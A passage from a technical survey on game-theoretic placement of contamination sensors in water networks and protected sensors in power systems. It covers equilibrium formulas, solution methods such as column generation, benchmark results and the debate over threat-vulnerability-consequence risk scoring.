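and never strikes anything else. If the operator leaves one of these components unmonitored, it adds *w*(*i*) × (1/*w*(*i*))/*S* = 1/*S* to the expected loss. The weight cancels, so every gap costs the operator the same amount. With *b* sensors, the operator can monitor at most *b* of the *p* components and must leave at least *p* − *b* exposed. The expected loss is therefore at least (*p* − *b*)/*S* for every possible placement.

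This number is equal to *V*. At the *p* locations with weights above *V*, the probabilities 1 − *V*/*w*(*i*) add up to *p* − *VS*. Setting this equal to *b* gives

*V* = (*p* − *b*)/*S*.

The operator can hold the loss to *V* and the attacker can force it up to *V*, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

Milošević and colleagues present the solution in a slightly different form, which avoids having to solve an equation for *V*. They number the locations from the most critical to the least and define *p* as the largest *j* for which

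(*j* − *b*)/(1/*w*(1) + … + 1/*w*(*j*)) ≤ *w*(*j*).

The left-hand side is the loss that the attacker can force by spreading the attack over the *j* most critical locations. Adding another location raises this loss only if its weight is greater than the loss the attacker can already force. An attacker who works down the list should therefore stop at the first location that fails this test, and the operator can ignore everything from there on. (If a location's weight is exactly *V*, this definition includes it in *p*, but its placement probability is still 0 and the game value does not change.)

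### Four locations

Suppose four locations each monitor one component: a pump of weight 1, a tank of weight 0.5, a pipe of weight 0.25 and a hydrant of weight 0.1. The reciprocals of the weights are 1, 2, 4 and 10. With one sensor, an attacker who spreads the attack over the pump and the tank can force a loss of (2 − 1)/(1 + 2) = 1/3. Adding the pipe would reduce this to (3 − 1)/(1 + 2 + 4) = 2/7, so the attacker leaves it out. So *p* = 2 and *V* = 1/3.

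The same calculation for two and three sensors gives the following placement probabilities.

| | Weight | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 1 | 2/3 | 6/7 | 16/17 |
| Tank | 0.5 | 1/3 | 5/7 | 15/17 |
| Pipe | 0.25 | 0 | 3/7 | 13/17 |
| Hydrant | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 7/17 |
| Game value *V* | | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/17 |

An operator with two sensors can put them at the pump and the tank with probability 4/7, at the pump and the pipe with probability 2/7, and at the tank and the pipe with probability 1/7. On average, the operator uses the first placement four days a week, the second two days and the third one day.

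With one sensor, the equilibrium placement does much better than some obvious alternatives.

| Rule for one sensor | Pump | Tank | Pipe | Hydrant | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always at the pump | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to weight | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

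An operator who cycles the sensor over the smallest set cover, which here consists of all four locations, uses each location with equal probability. This strategy is optimal when the weights are equal, but with these weights it is the worst of the four rules, and the operator would do better not to randomize.

Placing a single sensor in proportion to weight is not optimal, because the sensor spends 19% of its time on the pipe and the hydrant, which a well-informed attacker would not choose even if they were never monitored. The rule does give the tank half as much sensor time as the pump, which is also the ratio at equilibrium. With two sensors, the rule is impossible to follow because it would require monitoring the pump with probability 1.08.

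### Components that go unmonitored

In the equal-weight game of Dahan and colleagues, an operator who faces few enough attacks monitors every component some of the time. With unequal weights, the operator may never monitor some components, even against a single attack. An operator with one sensor never monitors the pipe or the hydrant. An attack on either always succeeds, but the attacker gains only 0.25 or 0.1, compared with an average of 1/3 from an attack on the pump or the tank.

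The equal-weight result for separate monitoring sets also follows from the formula for *V*. If all *n* locations have weight 1, then *V* = 1 − *b*/*n*. This is less than 1, so no location falls below the threshold, and each gets a sensor with probability *b*/*n*.

Even an important component may go unmonitored. Suppose an operator has ten sensors for 100 separate locations, of which 99 have weight 1 and one has weight 0.89. The 99 locations alone give *V* = 1 − 10/99, or about 0.90, which is more than 0.89, so the operator should never monitor the last one. If its weight were 1, it would have a sensor 10% of the time. When sensors are scarce, *V* is close to the largest weight, and a small difference in criticality can decide whether a component gets any monitoring. The quality of the placement then depends heavily on how accurately the operator judged the weights.

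Whether a component goes unmonitored also depends on the number of sensors. In the four-location example, a second sensor lowers *V* to 1/7, which is below the pipe's weight, so the pipe gets a sensor three days in seven.

### The attacker prefers less critical targets

The attacker in the four-location example uses these probabilities.

| | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
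| Pump | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/17 |
| Tank | 2/3 | 2/7 | 2/17 |
| Pipe | 0 | 4/7 | 4/17 |
| Hydrant | 0 | 0 | 10/17 |
| Share of attacks detected | 44% | 57% | 58% |

Among the components it strikes, the attacker hits the less critical ones more often. Suppose the pump is twice as critical as the tank. If the attacker struck both equally often, a sensor at the pump would prevent twice as much expected loss as one at the tank. The operator would then keep the sensor at the pump, and every attack there would fail. Striking the tank twice as often removes the operator's reason to favor the pump. If all components are equally critical and their monitoring sets don't overlap, every location has the same probability of attack.

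Past attacks can be a misleading guide to where sensors are needed. With three sensors, 59% of attacks at equilibrium are on the hydrant, whose location has a sensor only 41% of the time. The attacker avoids the pump only because it nearly always has a sensor, so moving sensors from the pump to the hydrant in response to these attacks could make the pump a target.

The share of attacks detected is also a poor measure of security when the weights differ. A third sensor hardly changes this share but reduces the expected loss from 1/7 to 1/17, because it drives the attacker toward less valuable targets. Cycling the three sensors evenly over the four locations would guarantee a detection rate of 75%, but the worst-case loss, from an attack on the pump, would be 0.25, more than four times the equilibrium loss. Dahan and colleagues could use a target detection rate to decide how many sensors to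 buy because all their components had the same weight.

### More sensors, more locations

Milošević and colleagues proved that an operator with more sensors never uses fewer locations, as long as the monitoring sets are separate. An additional sensor lowers *V*, so any location whose weight exceeded the old threshold also exceeds the new one, and other locations may now exceed it too. The attacker's list of targets grows in the same way.

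The equilibrium placement differs from always putting sensors at the most critical locations. An operator who permanently put two sensors at the pump and the tank would lose 0.25 to an attack on the pipe, compared with 1/7 at equilibrium. With three sensors fixed at the three most critical locations, the operator would lose 0.1 to an attack on the hydrant, compared with 1/17 at equilibrium. At equilibrium, even the pump sometimes has no sensor, unless the operator has enough sensors for all four locations.

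In the equal-weight game, the cycling strategy uses the same smallest cover for any number of sensors, and having more sensors only means that the operator visits each location more often. With unequal weights, adding sensors may also require new locations, so a utility that installs sensor mountings only at the locations it uses today might have to install more when it buys another sensor.

Unequal criticality also changes the benefit of each additional sensor. With equal weights and separate sets, each sensor reduces the expected loss by the same amount, 1/*n*. In the four-location example, the first sensor reduces it by 0.67, from 1 to 1/3, the second by 0.19, the third by 0.08 and the fourth by 0.06. While the operator keeps using the same *p* locations, each sensor reduces the loss by 1/*S*. Once the sensors spread to less critical locations, *S* grows and each additional sensor reduces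 the loss by less.

### One sensor with overlapping monitoring sets

When monitoring sets overlap, the operator can no longer reduce each location to its most critical component, because a sensor elsewhere may also monitor that component. With one sensor, the game is still easy to solve, because the chance that a component is unmonitored is the total probability of placing the sensor at locations that do not monitor it.

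Milošević and colleagues wrote the operator's problem as a linear program with one variable *x*(*v*) for each location:

maximize Σ *x*(*v*) subject to Σ *x*(*v*) ≤ 1/*w*(*e*) for every component *e*.

The sum to be maximized runs over all locations, while the sum in each constraint runs over only the locations that do not monitor *e*. The attacker's program is the dual, with one variable *y*(*e*) for each component:

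minimize Σ *y*(*e*)/*w*(*e*) subject to Σ *y*(*e*) ≥ 1 for every location *v*.

Here the sum in each constraint runs over the components that a sensor at *v* does not monitor. All the variables are non-negative.

The programs come from dividing the ordinary equilibrium conditions, as in von Neumann's hide-and-seek game. If the sensor is at *v* with probability σ(*v*), the loss from an attack on *e* is *w*(*e*) times the total σ of the locations that do not monitor *e*. This loss must be at most *V*. Let *x*(*v*) = σ(*v*)/*V*. Dividing the condition by *w*(*e*)*V* gives the constraint in the operator's program. The probabilities sum to 1, so the *x*'s sum to 1/*V*, and maximizing this sum minimizes *V*. For the attacker, *y*(*e*) is the attack probability τ(*e*) times *w*(*e*), divided by *V*. It measures how much an attack on *e* contributes to the loss when no sensor monitors *e*.

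By duality, both programs have the same optimal value *J*, and

*V* = 1/*J*, σ(*v*) = *x*(*v*)/*J*, τ(*e*) = *y*(*e*)/(*J* *w*(*e*)).

The only condition is that no single location forms a set cover.

The seven-component network from the first section shows how the programs work. Only location X monitors component 1, only Y monitors component 5 and only Z monitors component 7, and all three components have weight 0.5. Their constraints are

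*x*(Y) + *x*(Z) ≤ 2, *x*(X) + *x*(Z) ≤ 2, *x*(X) + *x*(Y) ≤ 2.

Adding them and dividing by 2 shows that the three *x*'s can total at most 3. Setting each to 1 achieves this and satisfies the other constraints, so *J* = 3 and *V* = 1/3. The operator puts the sensor at each location a third of the time, and the attacker strikes components 1, 5 and 7 with equal probability.

### What carries over to overlapping sets

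In any equilibrium placement, the operator monitors each component *e* with probability at least 1 − *V*/*w*(*e*), where *w*(*e*) is the component's weight and *V* is the attacker's expected payoff in equilibrium. A component with a weight above *V* therefore always has some chance of being monitored, and this minimum probability rises with its weight. A component with a weight below *V* can go unmonitored, and the attacker never strikes it. These results follow from the definition of *V*, so they also hold for several sensors that monitor overlapping sets.

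With separate sets, the operator monitors the most critical component at each location with exactly the minimum probability, but with overlapping sets the probability may be higher. In the seven-component network, components 2 and 6 have weights below 1/3 and need no monitoring, but the operator monitors each a third of the time because a sensor that protects component 1 or 7 also protects them. Components 3 and 4, which have weight 0.8, need monitoring at least 58% of the time and get it 67% of the time because two locations monitor each. The attacker therefore never strikes components 3 and 4, although they are the most critical in the network, whereas with separate sets the most critical component is always a target.

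The rule that the attacker strikes more critical targets less often holds only partly when sets overlap. Milošević and colleagues pointed out that it holds for any two components with the same positive value of *y*. When the sets are separate, the most critical components at all the monitored locations have the same *y*, but overlap can make the values differ.

Suppose a network has one pump of weight 2/3 and three valves of weight 1/2 each. One sensor location monitors only the pump, and each of the other three monitors a different pair of valves. At equilibrium, the single sensor is at the pump's location with probability 1/2 and at each of the others with probability 1/6, and the value of the game is 1/3. The attacker strikes the pump with probability 1/3 and each valve with probability 2/9, so the most critical component is attacked most often. The valves are less useful to the attacker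 than their weights suggest because a sensor can protect two of them at once.

An operator with a larger budget may need fewer locations. If the network consists of only the three valves and the three locations that each monitor a different pair of them, an operator with one sensor must use all three locations equally. An operator with two sensors can monitor all the valves by fixing the sensors at any two locations, so the third is unnecessary. A larger budget can add components to the set that must get some monitoring, but it never removes any, because *V* never rises when the operator has more sensors.

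The one-sensor programs are small. A network with 1,000 junctions that are both components and possible sensor locations needs 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, not counting the requirement that the variables be non-negative. But the programs give a numerical answer for one network at a time, whereas the formula for separate sets shows how the placement depends on the weights.

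## Computing placements for large networks with overlapping sensors, 2019 to 2023

A water utility usually has several sensors, and their monitoring sets overlap. The exact solutions of 2019 do not cover this case, so Milošević and colleagues looked for good approximations. They began with a strategy that cycles the sensors over a smallest set cover, which is easy to compute. Dahan and colleagues had used it for components of equal weight, and it had come close to the best detection rate on 13 water networks.

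### How cycling fails when weights differ

Suppose an operator has one sensor, and a pump of weight 1 and a hydrant of weight 0.1 can each be monitored only from its own location. The smallest cover consists of both locations, so an operator who cycles over it leaves the pump exposed half the time and loses 0.5 on average to an attack there. The best placement puts the sensor at the pump with probability 10/11 and at the hydrant with probability 1/11, which limits the expected loss to 1/11, or about 0.09.

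The attacker's matching strategy, which is to pick a target at random from a largest packing, also does badly. The attacker strikes the pump and the hydrant equally often, so the operator can keep the sensor at the pump and lose only 0.05 on average.

Milošević and colleagues calculated how far apart these two results can be in any network. Let *n* be the size of a smallest cover and *m* the size of a largest packing, and let *w*max and *w*min be the largest and smallest weights. An operator who cycles *b* sensors over the cover leaves each component exposed with probability at most 1 − *b*/*n*, so the expected loss is at most *w*max(1 − *b*/*n*). An attacker who picks at random from the packing can force a loss of at least *w*min(1 − *b*/*m*). The game value lies between these two numbers. If *b* is less than *m*, the difference between them is

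ε = *b* *w*min (1/*m* − 1/*n*) + (*w*max − *w*min)(1 − *b*/*n*).

(If *b* is between *m* and *n*, *b* replaces *m* in the formula.) Neither player can gain more than ε by abandoning these strategies.

The first term comes from the difference in size between the cover and the packing. It would remain even if all the weights were equal, and it is zero when *n* = *m*. The second term comes from the spread of the weights, and only additional sensors can reduce it. In the example with the pump and the hydrant, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45, which is the difference between 0.5 and 0.05.

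In a realistic network, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a smallest cover has 19 locations, a largest packing has 18 components, the weights range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the operator has five sensors. The first term is then 0.003 and the second is 0.44, so the operator learns only that the game value is between 0.14 and 0.59. With 17 sensors, the second term falls to 0.06, but the operator is then only two sensors short of a full cover.

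The bound can also be too pessimistic because it uses only the largest and smallest weights. A single unimportant hydrant can make the bound large even in a network where cycling is close to optimal.

### Concentrating on the most critical group

A simple repair works when a group of components has the largest weight and the others matter much less. The operator finds a smallest cover for that group, cycles the sensors over it and ignores the rest of the network.

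For example, suppose ten mains have weight 1, a hundred side pipes have weight 0.3, and each has its own sensor location. An operator who cycles four sensors over all 110 locations loses 0.96 on average to an attack on a main. Cycling them over only the ten mains reduces this to 0.6. The side pipes are then unmonitored, but an attack on one causes a loss of only 0.3, so the attacker still prefers the mains.

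Milošević and colleagues proved that the repair is safe as long as no component outside the group has a weight above *w*max(1 − *b*/*n*), where *n* is now the size of the group's cover. In the example, this holds for up to seven sensors. With eight, the loss at the mains would fall to 0.2 and the attacker would switch to the side pipes. If the group's smallest cover and largest packing have the same size, as they do here, the strategy is an exact equilibrium placement. It is less useful if there is no clear gap in weight below the most critical group.

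### Column generation

A more general way to improve on cycling is column generation, a standard method for linear programs with too many variables to list. The operator's program has one variable for each possible placement, but an optimal solution needs only a few of them. Column generation starts with a short list of placements and adds others only when they would help:

1. Start with the placements that the operator uses when cycling over a smallest cover.
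2. Solve the operator's linear program using only the placements on the list. The solution gives the best probabilities for these placements and their worst-case loss, *z*. The dual solution gives the attack probabilities τ(*e*) that are hardest for these placements to deal with.
3. Search all possible placements for the one with the lowest expected loss against those attack probabilities.
4. If that loss is below *z*, add the placement to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

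The name comes from the matrix of the linear program, in which each placement is a column.

When the method stops, *z* is exactly the game value, because the operator can limit the loss to *z* and no placement does better against the attacker's current probabilities. An operator who stops early still has a usable placement with a known worst-case loss. The loss found in step 3 is a lower limit on the game value, so the gap between it and the worst-case loss shows how much improvement may remain.

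In the four-location network from the previous section, the pump, tank, pipe and hydrant have weights 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and the operator has two sensors. Cycling uses four placements equally often: pump and tank, tank and pipe, pipe and hydrant, and hydrant and pump. Its worst-case loss is 0.5, from an attack on the pump.

Solving the linear program for these four placements changes their probabilities to 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0.4, which reduces the loss to 0.2. The attacker's probabilities are 1/5 for the pump and 4/5 for the pipe. The best response is to monitor the pump and the pipe, a pair not on the list. Adding it and solving the program again reduces the loss to 1/7. This is the game value from the previous section, so no other placement can reduce the loss further and the method stops.

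Step 3 is the difficult part, because there may be trillions of placements to search. Milošević and colleagues wrote it as an integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let *x*(*v*) be 1 if location *v* gets a sensor and 0 otherwise, and let *y*(*e*) be 1 if component *e* is left exposed and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

minimize Σ τ(*e*) *w*(*e*) *y*(*e*) subject to *y*(*e*) + Σ *x*(*v*) ≥ 1 for every component *e*, and Σ *x*(*v*) ≤ *b*,

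where the sum in the first constraint runs over the locations that monitor *e*. The number of variables is the number of locations plus the number of components, however many sensors the operator has. Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, but commercial software often solves large ones quickly.

Like column generation, RSense, the multiplicative weights method from 2011, searches for a good placement against a changing mixture of attacks. But RSense changes the mixture by a fixed rule and weights the placements from all rounds equally, whereas column generation finds the best probabilities for the placements on its list.

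### Tests on two Kentucky networks

Milošević and colleagues tested column generation on models of two water systems in Kentucky, ky4 and ky8. *04 KY 4* (Hoagland, 2016) describes ky4 as having 162 miles of pipe, four tanks and two pumps. The University of Kentucky's *Water Distribution System Database* lists 1,614 pipes for ky8. In the tests, ky4 had 964 nodes and ky8 had 1,332. Contaminants could be injected and sensors placed at any node, and the weights were random.

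Computing the set cover and finding an equilibrium placement took at most 1,180 seconds (about 20 minutes) in total, which is fast enough for a utility that revises its schedule once a month. However, the time rose rapidly with the number of sensors and the size of the network, and Milošević and colleagues expected the method to become inefficient beyond several thousand nodes.

They also measured the benefit of stopping column generation early. With 150 sensors in ky8, the worst-case loss started at about twice the game value and fell to 1.11 times that value after 700 rounds, which took 391 seconds. Reaching the equilibrium took about three times as long.

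### Choosing locations and probabilities together

In 2023, Milošević and colleagues published a faster method that does not build up a list of placements. It chooses the locations and their placement probabilities, turns the probabilities into a randomized placement, and calculates how far the result could be from the best possible one. The paper gives each component a security level φ, which corresponds to a criticality weight of *w* = 1 − φ. The operator aims to raise the lowest expected security level, which is the same as reducing the worst-case expected loss.

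The first step selects a set of locations, *C*, where the operator may put sensors, and a placement probability ρ(*v*) for each. Let *w*(*v*) be the weight of the most critical component that a sensor at *v* monitors. The problem is to

minimize *z* subject to

*w*(*v*)(1 − ρ(*v*)) ≤ *z* for every location *v* in *C*,

*w*(*e*) ≤ *z* for every component *e* that no location in *C* monitors,

where the placement probabilities lie between 0 and 1, add up to *b* and are zero outside *C*.

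Any solution guarantees a loss of at most *z*. If a location *v* in *C* monitors a component, that component has weight at most *w*(*v*) and can be exposed only when *v* is empty. If no location in *C* monitors the component, its weight is at most *z*.

Adding a location to *C* protects more components but leaves less sensor time for the other locations. *C* can therefore leave uncovered any components that are not critical enough to matter. Once *C* is known, the probabilities follow from the formula for separate monitoring sets, so the difficult part is choosing *C*. An integer program chooses it using one yes-or-no variable and one probability for each location. A network with 420 locations needs 420 yes-or-no variables and 420 probabilities, plus *z*, whether the operator has two sensors or fifteen.

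If the monitoring sets are separate, the method gives an exact equilibrium placement. If all the weights are equal, the method gives the same probabilities as cycling, and *C* is a smallest set cover. Finding a smallest set cover is NP-hard, so the first step is also NP-hard.

### From probabilities to placements

The second step uses the algorithm by Dziubiński and Roy from the previous section. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* gives a more general version and explains how it works. The algorithm takes the *b* locations with the highest placement probabilities as the first placement. It gives this placement as much probability as it can while keeping the remaining probabilities achievable, then repeats the process with those remaining probabilities.

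The probability assigned to a placement has two upper limits. It cannot exceed the smallest placement probability among the chosen locations, or at least one of them would hold a sensor too often. It also cannot exceed 1 minus the largest placement probability among the locations left out, or at least one of those would hold a sensor too rarely.

In the four-location example with two sensors, the pump, tank and pipe have placement probabilities of 6/7, 5/7 and 3/7. The first placement puts sensors at the pump and the tank. Its probability can be at most 5/7, the tank's total, and at most 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, which leaves enough for the pipe, so it gets 4/7. The pipe has a sensor for all of the remaining 3/7, with the other sensor at the pump for 2/7 and at the tank for 1/7. This gives the schedule of three placements from the previous section.

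Each round settles at least one location, which from then on either always has a sensor or never does. With *n* locations there are at most *n* rounds and *n* + 1 placements, and the running time grows with the square of *n*. This step takes far less computation than choosing *C*.

### A bound from weighted packings

The third step tells the operator how good the placement is by calculating a loss that the attacker can always force. Let *T* be any set packing with more than *b* components, and let *S* be the sum of 1/*w*(*e*) over those components. The attacker can use the strategy from the game with separate monitoring sets and strike each component in *T* with probability (1/*w*(*e*))/*S*. With *b* sensors, the operator can protect at most *b* of them, so the game value is at least

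(|*T*| − *b*)/*S*,

where |*T*| is the number of components in the packing.

The largest packing does not always give the best bound, because a component with a very small weight adds a lot to *S*. Three components of weight 1 give a bound of 2/3 against one sensor, but adding a fourth of weight 0.1 reduces it to 3/13. The attacker's problem is to find the packing with the highest bound, a ratio that an ordinary integer program cannot maximize directly. For packings of a fixed size, however, the problem is to minimize *S*, so Milošević and colleagues added a yes-or-no variable to the program for each possible size.

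The guarantee from the first step and the packing bound both use the weights of individual components, which the 2019 error bound does not. If the guarantee equals the packing bound, the placement is optimal, and the operator knows this without solving the full game.

### Components that several locations monitor

The seven-component network introduced at the start shows what the method can miss. A sensor at X monitors components 1, 2 and 3, one at Y monitors 3, 4 and 5, and one at Z monitors 4, 6 and 7. The weights are 0.8 for components 3 and 4, 0.5 for 1, 5 and 7, and 0.2 for 2 and 6, so *w*(*v*) is 0.8 for all three locations. With one sensor, the method compares choices of *C* such as these.

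| Locations in *C* | Loss limit for components they monitor | Largest weight left out | Guaranteed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X and Y | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X and Z | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X, Y and Z | 0.53 | none | 0.53 |

The best guarantee is 0.5. Every choice that achieves it leaves out a component of weight 0.5, so the attacker can cause that loss.

Using all three locations with equal probability is better because, as the previous section showed, it limits the loss to 1/3. The packing bound confirms that 1/3 is optimal. Components 1, 5 and 7 form a packing, and the reciprocals of their weights add up to 6, so the bound is (3 − 1)/6 = 1/3. A packing of components 3 and 7 includes a more critical target but gives a weaker bound of 0.31.

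The method rules out equal probabilities because it calculates the risk to component 3 as if only one location monitored it, when two do. This gives 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53 instead of 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.27. The method's placement has a loss of 0.5, which is 50% higher than necessary. The operator can see that something may be wrong because the guarantee of 0.5 is well above the packing bound of 1/3.

With two sensors, double coverage makes the method's guarantee too pessimistic but does not worsen its placement. The method uses each of the three locations with probability 2/3 and guarantees a loss of at most 0.27. The actual worst-case loss is only 1/6, the game value found in the first section. An operator should therefore recalculate the expected loss for each component after building the placement, which is easy with a list of at most *n* + 1 placements.

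The packing bound can also be loose. In the earlier network with three components of weight 1 and three locations that each monitor a different pair, the largest packing has one component, so the attacker's bound against one sensor is 0. The method guarantees a loss of at most 0.5, while the game value is 1/3.

In *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, McCann and Dahan (2023) found a similar effect in a real network. They studied components of equal weight and sensors of different accuracy, and their method assigned each component to just one location in a smallest cover. On a Kentucky network with 420 nodes, the method took 0.11 seconds and came close to the best detection performance with up to ten sensors. It fell further short of the best performance as they added sensors, because an operator with more sensors can gain more by coordinating the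 ones that monitor the same component.

### Results on a water network

Milošević and colleagues tested the three-step method on ky5, the Kentucky network from the first section. Its pipes were the components, its nodes were the sensor locations, and each pipe had a randomly chosen weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The tests used budgets smaller than the 19 sensors needed for a full cover.

The method guaranteed a security level that was on average 3.6% below the best achievable level. An operator who did not know the best level could have used the packing bound to show that the average gap was no more than 4.7%. The bound took less than 0.2 seconds to calculate.

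These percentages refer to the security level, which is 1 minus the loss, so the same gap can be a larger share of the loss. For example, if the best placement has an expected loss of 0.1, its security level is 0.9. A security level 3.6% lower is about 0.87, which means a loss of about 0.13, almost a third higher. The method is still accurate enough for most planning, especially since a utility can rarely estimate its weights to within a few percent.

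The method's placements also used fewer locations, at most 20, compared with up to 180 for column generation and multiplicative weights. Using fewer locations helps a utility that has to prepare each one and send crews there. Neither of the other methods limits the number of locations, however, so equally good placements with fewer than 180 may exist. With the three-step method, the operator can cap the number by adding one constraint to the integer program.

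Column generation was about 100 times faster than multiplicative weights on ky5, partly because multiplicative weights ran for 2,480 rounds to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. With few sensors, column generation found an exact equilibrium quickly, so an operator with a small budget and a network of this size may not need an approximation. Column generation's running time grew exponentially with the number of sensors, while the packing bound's running time changed little.

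### Results on a power system

The largest test used a standard model of a power system with 2,383 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The attacker could manipulate any one of 1,042 loads and hide the attack by making the ordinary sensors report normal readings. The operator could choose among 3,037 locations for protected sensors, whose readings the attacker could not falsify. A load's weight was higher if the attacker had to compromise fewer devices to hide an attack on it.

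Each method had ten minutes for each sensor budget. The gaps in the table again refer to the security level.

| Sensors | Three-step method: time | Three-step method: gap | Column generation: time | Column generation: gap | Multiplicative weights: time | Multiplicative weights: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 s | 0% | 71 s | 0% | 228 s | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1.9 s | 0% | 600 s | 0.4% | 245 s | 0.4% |
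| 150 | 13.2 s | 0% | 600 s | 1.1% | 303 s | 0.4% |
| 200 | 5.1 s | 0% | 600 s | 8% | 412 s | 0.3% |
| 250 | 174.2 s | 0% | 600 s | 15% | 581 s | 0.3% |
| 300 | 39.2 s | 0% | 600 s | 24% | 591 s | 0.3% |

The three-step method found an optimal placement for every budget. Its guarantee equaled the packing bound each time, which proves optimality without relying on the other two methods. Its average over these running times is 39 seconds, although the text of the paper gives 29. The slowest case, with 250 sensors, is consistent with a remark in the preprint by Milošević and colleagues that the hardest budgets are large but not too close to the size of a smallest cover.

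Column generation was exact only with 50 sensors and ran out of time with every larger number. With 300 sensors, its gap was still 24% when it stopped, but it might have reached the optimum with more time. Multiplicative weights, which was slower on ky5, stayed within 0.4% of the optimum here. Milošević and colleagues found the contrast interesting because the two methods solve almost the same integer program in each round, but they did not explain it.

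The number of locations in the three-step placements rose from 223 with 50 sensors to 318 with 100, and then only to 344 with 300. It rose in stages because the weights had only four possible values. The operator protects the most critical loads first and needs new locations only when there are enough sensors to start protecting the next group. With 300 sensors, column generation used 1,086 locations and multiplicative weights used 612.

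The method was exact on one power system, but it may not be exact on others, and it was not exact on ky5. Its speed on much larger networks is also uncertain. McCann and Dahan note that computers can find smallest set covers for networks with more than 100,000 nodes and components, but choosing locations for unequal weights is a harder problem. The largest published test had about 3,000 locations. Where the guarantee and the packing bound differ, Milošević and colleagues suggest using the three-step placement as the starting list for column generation. In the seven-component example with one sensor, if the method chose X and Y, column generation would add Z in its first round and reach the optimal loss of 1/3.

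## Where criticality weights come from and what errors in them cost, 2007 to 2026

An operator has to decide how critical each component is before computing a sensor placement, but the published water-network tests did not include that step. Milošević and colleagues used random weights for the Kentucky networks ky4, ky5 and ky8, although they noted in 2019 that a weight could represent the population an attack would affect. They based weights on the system itself only in their power-system test.

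Random weights are good enough for timing an algorithm or comparing its result with the optimum, but they give little idea of a real utility's schedule, because a city's important pipes probably cluster around its water sources, hospitals and densest districts. If the four possible values in the ky5 test are equally likely, a location that monitors ten pipes has a 94% chance of monitoring at least one pipe of the highest weight, so most large monitoring sets look equally critical. In a real network, a whole district might contain only unimportant pipes, and the differences between locations would matter more.

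A utility could get realistic weights from expert judgment, from simulations of harm, or from a mathematical model of how the system responds to an attack.

### Expert scores

Many security assessments score each target with the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm it then does. CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a seven-step method of this kind, from 2006, for infrastructure owners.

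Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that scores from this formula are a poor guide to placing defenses. One reason is that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose a pumping station is easy to attack only in the dry half of the year, when an outage would also do the most harm. Its vulnerability and consequence are both 1 in those months and 0 in the others. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the average of their product is 0.5. A second station with a vulnerability and consequence of 0.6 all year scores 0.36. The formula therefore ranks the second station higher, although an attack on the first does more harm on average.

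Cox also objected that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, and that an operator cannot use the scores to divide defenses well. The pump and valve from the first section illustrate the second problem. At equilibrium, the attacker strikes the pump with probability 1/3, the pump is unmonitored with probability 1/3, and its weight is 1, so its score is 1/9. The valve's score is 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 2/9. The two scores add up to the game value, 1/3, so they measure the risk correctly. But an analyst who ranked the targets by score would monitor the valve more often and the pump less, which would make the pump a better target and raise the worst-case loss.

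The same example suggests that a criticality weight should include the consequence of an attack, and perhaps the chance that an unmonitored attack would work, but not the likelihood of an attack, because the game determines where attacks are likely. If experts gave a component a low weight because they thought nobody would attack it, the operator might leave it unmonitored and so attract an attack.

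The US National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached similar conclusions. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a way to organize information, but rejected multiplying them to estimate terrorism risk, because the terms depend on each other, so a defense that changes one also changes the others. The formula works much better for natural hazards, which have long records and do not respond to defenses. The review judged only the department's natural-disaster methods adequate for making decisions, and recommended exploring game theory for intelligent adversaries.

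Ezell and four co-authors defended the formula in 2010, calling expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They saw no fundamental difference between estimating probabilities for terrorists and for engineered systems. Brown and Cox answered with counterexamples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always chooses the third, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

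In another example, which uses Brown and Cox's figures, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the experts' estimates. The attacker cares only about succeeding and can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can reduce this to 100,000 for one of the plans by preparing heavily for it, or to 200,000 for both by preparing lightly for each. The standard analysis predicts plan B and recommends preparing heavily for it. But the attacker might investigate first, discover that B would fail and switch to A.

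| Defense | Attacker learns nothing more | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns whether each plan would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out should prepare for both plans, which limits expected deaths to 144,000. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice whenever attackers may know more than the defender.

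Ezell replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternatives would work at full scale. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answers that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. This is logically correct, but the examples do not show how often the formula gives misleading results in practice. Replacing the formula with a monitoring game also solves only part of the problem. The game calculates the attack probabilities, but experts may still have to estimate the consequences, and those estimates can be just as subjective.

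### Simulated harm

A water utility can estimate consequences with the same software it uses to test sensor placements. It simulates an injection at each component with no sensors in place and counts the people who would receive a harmful dose. It then divides each count by the largest to give every component a weight between 0 and 1.

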